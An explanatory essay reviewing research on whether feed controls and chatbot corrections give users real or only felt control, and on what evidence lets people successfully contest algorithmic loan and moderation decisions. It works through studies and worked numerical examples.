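Several members of Vaccaro's team returned to the question in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025). They recruited from a random sample of American households, and 762 people remained in the main analysis. Each person browsed a Twitter feed on topics of their choice for 60 seconds, in one of five conditions.

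| Condition | People | Used the control |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in order of time, no control | 66 | n/a |
| Shuffled posts, no control | 66 | n/a |
| Working popularity slider | 254 | 32% |
| Fake popularity slider | 226 | 28% |
| Button that swaps the first two threads | 150 | 29% |

The researchers chose these conditions to test four explanations for a placebo effect. If people notice improvements because they expect a slider to improve the feed, the slider should please only those who use it. If they have learned to associate clicking with good results, the almost useless swap button should please them too. If they value having the option, even an unused slider should help. If shuffling turns up more surprising posts, a shuffled feed should do well without any control.

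Having a slider had very little effect. The largest difference between conditions, between the working slider and the shuffled feed with no control, was only about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, so the fake slider did no better. The results fitted only the explanation based on expectations. People who used either slider were probably slightly more satisfied, and using the fake one raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8 to 12 per cent. The estimated increase for the working slider was no larger, so feeling in control did not indicate whether the slider worked.

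People chose whether to use the slider, so those who did may have been different from the start. Hsu and colleagues adjusted for some likely differences, such as how much people generally believe they control events in their lives. The low rate of use also helps to explain the small average effect. If a slider affects only the 30 per cent who use it, they would have to become more than three points happier to raise the overall average by one point.

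Another likely reason the two studies' results differ is that Vaccaro and colleagues showed only ten posts at a time. Moving the slider, even the fake one, let people see different posts, which is a real benefit. In the later study, people could scroll down to see more. Hsu and colleagues repeated the comparison with Twitter users reading their own feeds, some of whom tried every version in turn, and again found little effect. They did not test the ten-post limit.

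Hsu and colleagues measured felt control by combining agreement with "I felt in control" and disagreement with "The feed was the result of forces I couldn't control". This measure had its own problem, because answers to the two correlated at only 0.36, compared with 0.66 for the two questions about satisfaction. Jane could agree with both statements if she felt free to move the slider but knew that Twitter had written the rules. Among the people reading their own feeds, those who had a slider and left it alone still felt more in control, but they did not enjoy the feed more. Hsu and colleagues suggest that when these people reported feeling in control, they meant they could have changed the feed, while people who used the slider meant they had changed it.

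### Choosing a lottery number

The idea that a meaningless choice makes people feel powerful predates social media. In 1975, Ellen Langer reported that people who had picked their own lottery ticket were more reluctant to part with it than people who had been given one. Many psychologists concluded that choosing a ticket had made people feel more likely to win.

Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, tested whether making a choice gives people an illusion of control in 17 experiments with 10,825 people. In one, participants either chose three numbers from one to six or received three at random, and won a small prize if the computer drew one of them. Those who chose rated their chances at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, and those who didn't at 5.45. In another, people bet an average of 21 cents on their number whether or not they had chosen it. People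 who chose one of four identical chocolates enjoyed it about as much as people who got one at random.

When choosing did seem to raise confidence, people's existing beliefs explained it. Suppose 30 of 100 people think the middle of three tickets is lucky. If everyone chooses, all 30 pick it and feel confident. If the experimenter hands out tickets at random, only about ten of the 30 get the middle one. People who choose are therefore more confident on average, even though choosing didn't change what anyone believed about the tickets.

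This makes it less likely that a pointless setting would convince many people that their recommendations had improved. But Klusowski and colleagues mostly asked people how likely a good result was, not whether they felt in control. Someone can feel free to choose any number while knowing that the choice won't help them win. A lottery player also soon finds out whether the number won, whereas a social media user may never learn whether a setting worked.

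### Do the platforms' buttons work?

To measure actual control, researchers have to compare what happens when people press a button with what would have happened otherwise. Mozilla did this for YouTube in *Does This Button Work?* (2022). Nearly 23,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting a recommended video. Depending on the volunteer's group, pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, for comparison, nothing. The researchers then counted how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

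| Feedback sent to YouTube | Reduction in similar videos | Still recommended, for every 100 without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 57 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 71 |
| "Dislike" | 12% | 88 |
| "Not interested" | 11% | 89 |

YouTube objected that it did not intend its controls to filter out whole topics or viewpoints. This is a fair objection, because if "Not interested" is meant only to stop one video from being shown again, it could work perfectly and still do badly in Mozilla's test. But Jane might reasonably expect to see fewer car crashes after rejecting one video of a crash, and she couldn't tell from the label that this might not happen.

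A later study, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024), found a much stronger effect. Liu, Wu and Resnick created automated accounts that watched videos on one subject until YouTube recommended more of them. They then tried several ways to remove those recommendations. Clicking "Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88 per cent of the unwanted recommendations on the home page. None of the methods had much effect on the recommendations beside a video that was already playing.

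The two results are less contradictory than they look. Liu, Wu and Resnick measured what the button can do for a determined user, with automated accounts that had short histories and used it systematically against a single subject. Mozilla measured roughly what it did for ordinary users, since its volunteers had their own viewing histories, pressed the button when they felt like it, and kept watching other things that might bring similar videos back.

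The more recent figures from Meta's experiments on Instagram don't settle the question. Meta compared its improved way of removing unwanted subjects with its existing filter, so the figures don't show how well the whole control works compared with having no control. Outsiders can't easily test this, because only Meta can randomly switch the control off for some users.

Users' impressions are a poor substitute for these tests. In a survey that accompanied Mozilla's experiment, about 39 per cent of respondents said YouTube's controls had not affected their recommendations at all. Liu, Wu and Resnick surveyed 300 American users, and those who knew about "Not interested" rated its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5. Neither group could compare their recommendations with those of a second account that had given no feedback. If Jane sees four car-crash videos this week, she can't tell how many she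 would have seen without her feedback.

### A little control goes a long way

Even a small amount of real control can change whether people accept an algorithm. People often stop using one after seeing it make mistakes, even if they make worse mistakes themselves. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Participants predicted students' percentile ranks on a maths test and earned more for better predictions. They chose beforehand between using their own judgement and relying on a statistical model that was off by an average of 17.5 percentiles.

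Only 32 per cent of participants chose to use the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with 76 per cent when they could adjust each prediction by up to ten percentiles. In a second experiment, 47 per cent chose the model when they couldn't adjust its predictions, compared with about 70 per cent when they could, with little difference between limits of ten, five and two percentiles. Participants who could adjust the model's predictions also made better predictions themselves, mostly because they were more willing to use the model.

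Letting people adjust a useful model's forecasts by two percentiles does little harm. But an organisation can also use such a small concession to gain acceptance while giving up almost nothing. Suppose Jane's bank let its staff adjust any credit score by two points. The staff might object less to the software, but they could raise Jane's score only from 74 per cent to 76, and the bank would still refuse her.

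The kind of control also seems to matter. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, repeated the experiment and mostly confirmed that people were more willing to use a model whose predictions they could adjust. Letting people choose the type of algorithm also made them more willing to use the model, but letting them choose which facts about the students it considered did not. This is discouraging for scrutable models, because correcting a profile is closer to changing a model's inputs than its output. However, participants were choosing facts about strangers, and people may care more about facts concerning themselves.

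### Correcting a chatbot

In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 chatbot users, most of them young students who used one daily. Those who were more comfortable telling a chatbot it was wrong tended to be more satisfied (a correlation of 0.38) and to feel more in control (0.30). Checking a chatbot's answers before acting on them had almost no correlation with feeling in control (0.06).

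These results do not show that making corrections causes people to feel in control. Confident people may be more willing both to correct a chatbot and to say that they control it. Pyae asked whether people felt comfortable correcting the chatbot, but not how often they did so or whether the corrections changed its responses. A correlation of 0.30 means that differences in one answer account for only about 9 per cent of the differences in the other.

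The survey's more useful finding is that many people were satisfied with a tool they did not think they controlled. Satisfaction averaged 4.22 out of 5 and felt control 3.33, and fewer than half of the participants agreed that they felt in control. The two averages come from different questions, so the exact size of the gap means little, but the correlation between satisfaction and felt control was only 0.32. A company that tracks only satisfaction could miss this. Pyae suggests making corrections persist and letting people manage the preferences a chatbot remembers, both of which would give them more actual control.

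### Testing feeling and effect together

An experiment could test whether people can tell when a control works. Suppose some Mynews readers ask for fewer crime stories. Mynews tells them all in advance that some changes will start late, then carries out half of the requests immediately and the other half a week later. Within each half, it shows a random selection of readers an accurate count of the crime stories on their front page before and after the request. The results might look like this, with felt control rated on a seven-point scale.

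| Result after one week | Request left for a week | Request carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Crime stories per 100 | 20 | 8 |
| Felt control without the count | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Felt control with the count | 2.8 | 6.0 |

In this invented example, the control removes 12 crime stories in every 100. Readers who don't see the count feel almost equally in control whether the control works or not, so their ratings are no evidence of whether it works. When readers see the count, their ratings follow what Mynews did. A company that tested only the top row would know that its control worked but not that readers couldn't tell. If it relied instead on a questionnaire without the count, it would have been pleased with a control that did nothing.

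Limiting the experiment to people who have made a request avoids diluting the effect, as happened in the slider study, where about 70 per cent never touched the control. The service would need to report separately how many readers ever made a request. The questionnaire should ask "Could you have changed what you saw?" and "Did you change what you saw?" separately, because people who are asked whether they felt in control seem to answer either one. As with questionnaires about reflection, the answers are more useful when compared with a record of what happened.

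Researchers should also check whether the change helped people, because the YourNews readers had real control over their profiles and got worse recommendations. To do this, they would need to ask each person at the start what they wanted from the news. Jane might get the cut in crime stories she asked for, notice it, and still not see the unemployment figures before polling day.

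## What makes a challenge to a decision succeed?

Someone who contests a loan refusal can feel that the bank listened and still not get the loan. They can also get the loan while the bank keeps refusing other people for the same bad reason. To get a refusal reversed, applicants usually have to show that it was wrong, and lenders' explanations often don't help them do that.

### One refusal and €5,000

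Jane's bank refused her an €8,000 loan because a credit bureau's model put her chance of repaying at 74 per cent, and the bank requires 80. Suppose the refusal letter adds that the bank would have approved the loan if she had earned €5,000 more a year. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change in the facts that would have changed the decision.

The letter is useful for recourse, since Jane could take extra shifts and apply again. But she can't tell from it whether the refusal was a mistake. Suppose another applicant, Ruth, has an identical file, including an unpaid phone bill. Ruth owes the money, so her score of 74 is correct. Jane's bill belongs to a stranger, and without it she would score 83. The bank's software receives the same data about both women, so both get the same letter, and its statement about the €5,000 is true for each of them. Jane might then work extra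 shifts for a year to make up for someone else's debt.

A different counterfactual would have helped her. If the letter had said the bank would have approved her without the unpaid bill, she would have spotted the error at once. Huang and Grote discuss a similar case in which a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. An explanation that mentioned the ratio would expose the mistake, because she can work out the correct figure herself. But such errors are more or less random, so the bank can't know in advance which counterfactual will reveal one. It would do better to show Aisha her file and ask whether it is right.

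### When an explanation looks wrong

An explanation can conflict with common sense, which seems like better evidence of a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 German loan records and found that it refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 marks. It would have approved the same applicant for 1,382 marks, though asking for more money should not make someone a safer borrower.

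The model has clearly made an error, but the error may be approving the larger loan. Suppose a lender's file contains one number, x, the applicant's true chance of repaying, and the lender requires x to be above 0.5. Its faulty model approves anyone with x between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.20 learns that the model would have approved them at 0.26, and complains that the two cases are almost the same. The applicant is right about that, but the lender should refuse both because both are below 0.5.

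Freiesleben and colleagues prove that two other common kinds of explanation, LIME and Anchors, have the same limitation. LIME estimates how much each fact pushes the model's prediction up or down for similar applicants. Anchors finds a set of facts that is nearly always enough to produce the same decision for similar applicants. Either can reveal a fault in how the model handles cases like the applicant's, even when the decision about the applicant is correct.

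The example with the 38 marks came from a model that few banks would use. It classified 68 per cent of the test applicants correctly, while approving everybody would have been correct for about 70 per cent. Such obvious oddities may be rarer in better models, though the proofs apply to those models too.

### Evidence that could reverse a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should lead a bank to change its decision by its own standards.

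One way to challenge a decision successfully is to show that a fact in the file is wrong. Suppose Jane proves that a bill in her file isn't hers, and the bureau runs the model again with the corrected data. The bank can't easily dismiss the new score of 83 without questioning the model it relies on. To find such errors, people need to see their data and test a limited number of alternative inputs.

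Another is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the bureau trains 100 models on the same records, varying only choices that nobody can defend as better or worse, such as the random numbers used to start the training. The models are equally accurate overall, but 65 would refuse Jane and 35 would approve her. If the right decision is to refuse her, 35 models are wrong. If it is to approve her, 65 are wrong. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 35 per cent chance of being wrong about her. In general, if the data are correct and a is the share of models that approve someone, then

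P(wrong decision) ≥ min(a, 1 − a).

This applies to the bureau's procedure before it picks a model. It doesn't mean that Jane's refusal has a 35 per cent chance of being wrong. If she really falls below the bank's threshold, the model that refused her was right. The split is a good reason to review her case but a weak reason to reverse the decision without a review. The bureau would also have to pick the comparison models at random, without using Jane's data, because otherwise it could choose ones that agreed with each other.

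The third is evidence about something that was not an input to the model. Suppose 100 applicants have each moved house three times in four years, and 74 of them would repay. The bank refuses them all, so it is wrong about 74 people. Forty of them, including Jane, can produce job contracts that explain the moves, and 36 of those 40 would repay. If the bank approves the 40, it makes four bad loans and still refuses 38 people who would have repaid, for a total of 42 mistakes instead of 74.

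Freiesleben and colleagues go further and say that a bank which makes the best use of extra evidence can expect no more mistakes than before. Their proof guarantees this only for an approval threshold of 50 per cent. Suppose Jane's bank approves applicants whose chance of repaying is above 80 per cent, and 162 of 200 applicants, or 81 per cent, would repay. The bank approves everyone and makes 38 bad loans. New evidence then divides the applicants into two groups of 100, in which 84 and 78 would repay. The bank now refuses the second group, so it makes 16 bad loans and refuses 78 people who would have repaid, a total of 94 mistakes. Appeals avoid this increase in mistakes if only refused applicants submit new evidence and the bank reverses a refusal only when the applicant's chance of repaying rises above 80 per cent.

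### Where the two papers differ

Huang and Grote set a lower standard for useful information: it should give grounds to review a decision, even if it doesn't give grounds to overturn it. The applicant who could have borrowed 38 marks more might meet that standard. But most models make errors somewhere, as Freiesleben and colleagues point out, so a bank that accepted every such oddity as grounds for review might have to re-examine a large share of its refusals.

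The papers also consider different kinds of wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out discrimination, but discrimination is Huang and Grote's best case for counterfactuals. An employer's model might predict performance accurately and still be unlawful if an applicant would have got an interview had they been white. That counterfactual alone could be enough for a challenge.

Other cases need more evidence. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. To make his case, he needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he also had to show that his illness explained the result and didn't affect his work.

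| What Jane can show | Should the bank review the refusal? | Should it reverse the refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| She would have got the loan with €5,000 more income | No | No |
| She would have got a slightly larger loan | Perhaps | No |
| Equally good models disagree about her | Yes | Not on this evidence alone |
| The bill isn't hers and her corrected score is 83 | Yes | Yes |
| Her contracts explain her moves | Yes | Yes, if they raise her chance of repaying above 80 per cent |
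| She would have got the loan if she were a man | Yes | It should at least decide again without considering sex |

An applicant may never receive the counterfactual that would help them. Being white or being a man might not have changed the result on its own, but being a white man might have. With n characteristics that the employer must not consider, and one alternative for each, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to test, which is three for two characteristics and 31 for five. An employer could also disclose only a harmless counterfactual, such as one about work experience.

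Both papers therefore propose letting people ask the model their own questions. Huang and Grote would limit the number, because unlimited questions could reveal private data or let someone copy the model. They would also provide case workers to help people choose what to ask. In one of their examples, a hospital's model rates Yaojun at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets can lead to fatigue through a lack of iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. He may know his diagnosis without realising that it undermines the prediction, and a case worker with medical knowledge could point this out.

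Case workers would make appeals more expensive, but Jane's example suggests that not everyone needs a case worker. She could check the phone bill alone, though she would need help to find out whether the model had treated her differently because of her sex.

### Does an appeal make a refusal seem fair?

Experiments on appeals mostly measure whether people consider a process fair. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) first showed 58 people five kinds of explanation for a refused home loan. Participants picked the two they thought would best tell the applicant what to use in a challenge. A counterfactual combined with a list of how much each fact had counted got 29 per cent of the choices, while a counterfactual alone got 17 per cent. This fits the argument that counterfactuals are a weak basis for a challenge, although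 no participant used the explanations to challenge a decision.

In the main experiment, 267 people read about Kim, a fictional person whose loan application a bank had refused. The researchers varied whether Kim got an explanation, whether an employee checked cases in which the software had low confidence, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday. Depending on the version, Kim also had no right to appeal, could object and send new information to the original decision-maker, or could ask a different person to decide again using the same information.

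Explanations made people rate the information Kim received as fairer, and the right to appeal made them rate the procedure as fairer. Checks by an employee had no detectable effect on either rating. The procedure also mattered more to people's overall fairness rating, which was about 0.87 points higher for each extra point on procedure and 0.27 points higher for each extra point on information.

People still didn't think Kim had much say. They rated, on a scale from −3 to 3, how much Kim could express views and influence the outcome.

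| Kim's options | Chance to express views | Influence over the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Object and send new information | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| Ask a different person to decide again | −0.65 | −1.30 |

The two kinds of appeal got similar fairness ratings overall, although they would probably correct different mistakes. Only the first would let Kim submit proof that a debt belonged to somebody else. The second might correct a bad judgement but would leave a false record in place. Fairness ratings are therefore a poor guide to which appeal would correct more decisions. Kim never actually appealed, so the experiment measured reactions to having the right to appeal. A real applicant who appealed and lost might feel differently.

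Of the 134 participants who saw an explanation, 51 asked for more information about the process or the software. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that to contest a system properly, people need to know why an organisation built and introduced it. Knowing this would help Jane argue that lenders shouldn't count house moves at all, but she wouldn't need it to dispute the phone bill.

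In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020), Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios tested several ways to appeal against automated content moderation. Compared with having no appeal, none made people consider the decision fairer or feel more in control. In their appeals, people objected to the decision itself, but they also objected to Facebook's use of automation, its inconsistency and its moderation of content in general, which a review of one post can't settle.

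The two experiments used different measures, which may explain part of the contrast between their results. Yurrita and colleagues' procedural scale included an item on whether Kim could get the decision corrected, and the right to appeal raised scores on that item far more than on any other. Some of the improvement therefore reflects only participants noticing that Kim could appeal.

### People who appeal and people who don't

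Many people with a right to appeal never use it. In Sarah Myers West's survey of social media users, which Lyons and colleagues describe, 245 of the 519 users had chosen not to appeal against a platform's moderation. Some said they didn't know how. Others expected no reply, and platforms had failed to answer some of the appeals they received.

Appeals that platforms process succeed fairly often. The European Commission has reported that users in the EU have challenged 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since 2024, and that platforms reversed almost 50 million of them, or about 30 per cent. In the first half of 2025, outside dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and ruled against the platform in 52 per cent of the cases they closed.

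These figures show that appeals correct many decisions, but they don't show how many decisions are wrong. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, users appeal against 50 removals, and the platform restores 15 posts. The reversal rate is 30 per cent. If the platform was right about the other 985 posts, its error rate is 1.5 per cent. If it wrongly removed another 200 posts whose removal nobody appealed against, its error rate is 21.5 per cent, but the reversal rate is still 30 per cent. A high reversal rate could mean that the platform makes many mistakes, that only people with strong cases appeal, or that reviewers are generous.

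Credit reports give a better estimate, because researchers have checked the files of people who hadn't complained. For the 2013 report that Solove cites, the US Federal Trade Commission had researchers review credit reports with 1,001 consumers. Of these, 262 disputed errors that might affect their credit scores, and 206 (79 per cent) got at least one change. But only about 5 per cent of the 1,001 moved into a better risk category, so roughly three-quarters of the successful disputes probably made little difference to the price of a loan. In 2015, the Commission followed up 121 people whose disputes had not been fully resolved. Eighty-four still believed their report was wrong, and half of those planned to give up.

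The consumers in that study had help from an expert, as Huang and Grote recommend, but people with few resources may need much more. In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (2024), Karusala and colleagues studied people seeking land ownership in rural India and affordable housing in American cities, who met serious obstacles to contesting decisions. They often depended on lawyers or charity workers, whose support could involve open-ended work well beyond filing one appeal. The people who most need a decision reversed may therefore be the least likely to ask. Karusala and colleagues conclude that organisations should do more to prevent wrongful refusals, as well as making them easier to contest.

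### Correcting the system for other people

If the bank reverses its refusal, Jane gets a loan, but other applicants benefit only if somebody asks what caused the mistake. In Australia, as Lyons and colleagues point out, an ombudsman can investigate faults in government decisions that no single case reveals. An organisation could also learn more from appeals by recording why the successful ones succeeded.

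| Why Jane's appeal succeeded | What to check for other people |
|---|---|
| The bill belonged to someone with the same name | Every debt the bureau matched by name alone |
| A review found for her after equally good models disagreed | Other refusals on which the models disagree |
| Her contracts explained her moves | Whether to ask all frequent movers why they moved |
| The model had counted her sex against her | Every decision the model has made |

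A bank that retrained its model only on successful appeals could make things worse for people who don't appeal. If nurses with a union representative win most of the appeals, the model may start approving nurses who move often while still refusing cleaners who have equally good reasons for moving. The bank should therefore also check a random sample of refusals that nobody contested.

None of the experiments on perceived fairness measured whether an appeal led to such checks. Participants might therefore approve just as much of an appeals process that never prevents the same mistake from happening again.

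### What human review adds

Many people want a human to hear their appeal. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) suggests that this is because they expect a person to be easier to influence than software. In the paper's online study, people who wanted more control over their lives more strongly preferred human review. Participants also valued interacting with the reviewer, to influence the decision and to make sure the reviewer understood them.

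That influence can improve a decision or distort it. Jane's job contracts might persuade a reviewer, but so might her confidence and good grammar, which aren't relevant. A written form that asks every refused applicant for missing evidence would keep much of the benefit and give less of an advantage to people who argue well.

People's preferences about the first decision are less consistent. Participants in a study by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach judged government decisions fairest when a human was heavily involved and used a machine's predictions, and least fair when the machine decided alone. Their beliefs about accuracy explained part of the difference. *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) found that people trusted the same assessment less when they thought it came from an algorithm. But in the survey reported in Brookings'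 *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers*, 52.2 per cent of participants chose an algorithm over a person, though more of them wanted a person when the stakes were higher.

Humans aren't necessarily more accurate than algorithms, even if people believe they are. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When overriding it, 90 per cent of the judges performed worse than the algorithm. The other 10 per cent performed better, apparently because they made good use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. These judges were making initial decisions, so the results may differ for appeals, in which people can point out specific mistakes. Still, the study is strong evidence against assuming that a second look by a human will improve a decision.

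Human review is most likely to make a decision more accurate when the reviewer gets new evidence and can act on it. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) treats both competence and the authority to change the result as necessary for human intervention. If a bank employee only rereads a customer's uncorrected file, the review may delay the answer without changing it.

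Human review might still make the process more legitimate. Participants in a study by Yurrita and colleagues considered an appeal to a different person more ethical than an appeal to the original decision-maker, although this result was exploratory and was the only difference the researchers found between the two. Legitimacy is a good reason to offer human review, but an organisation shouldn't present the review as a safeguard against errors unless it has checked that reviewers find them. It could check by secretly adding files with known mistakes to the appeals and counting how many of those mistakes the reviewers correct.

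Speed also matters. In the experiment about Kim's loan, 47 of the 267 participants mentioned it as an advantage of leaving humans out. The bank could keep that advantage for simple errors by letting Jane correct the phone bill online and running the model again immediately. A person would then need to review her case only if she was still below 80 per cent, and could spend that time on her contracts.
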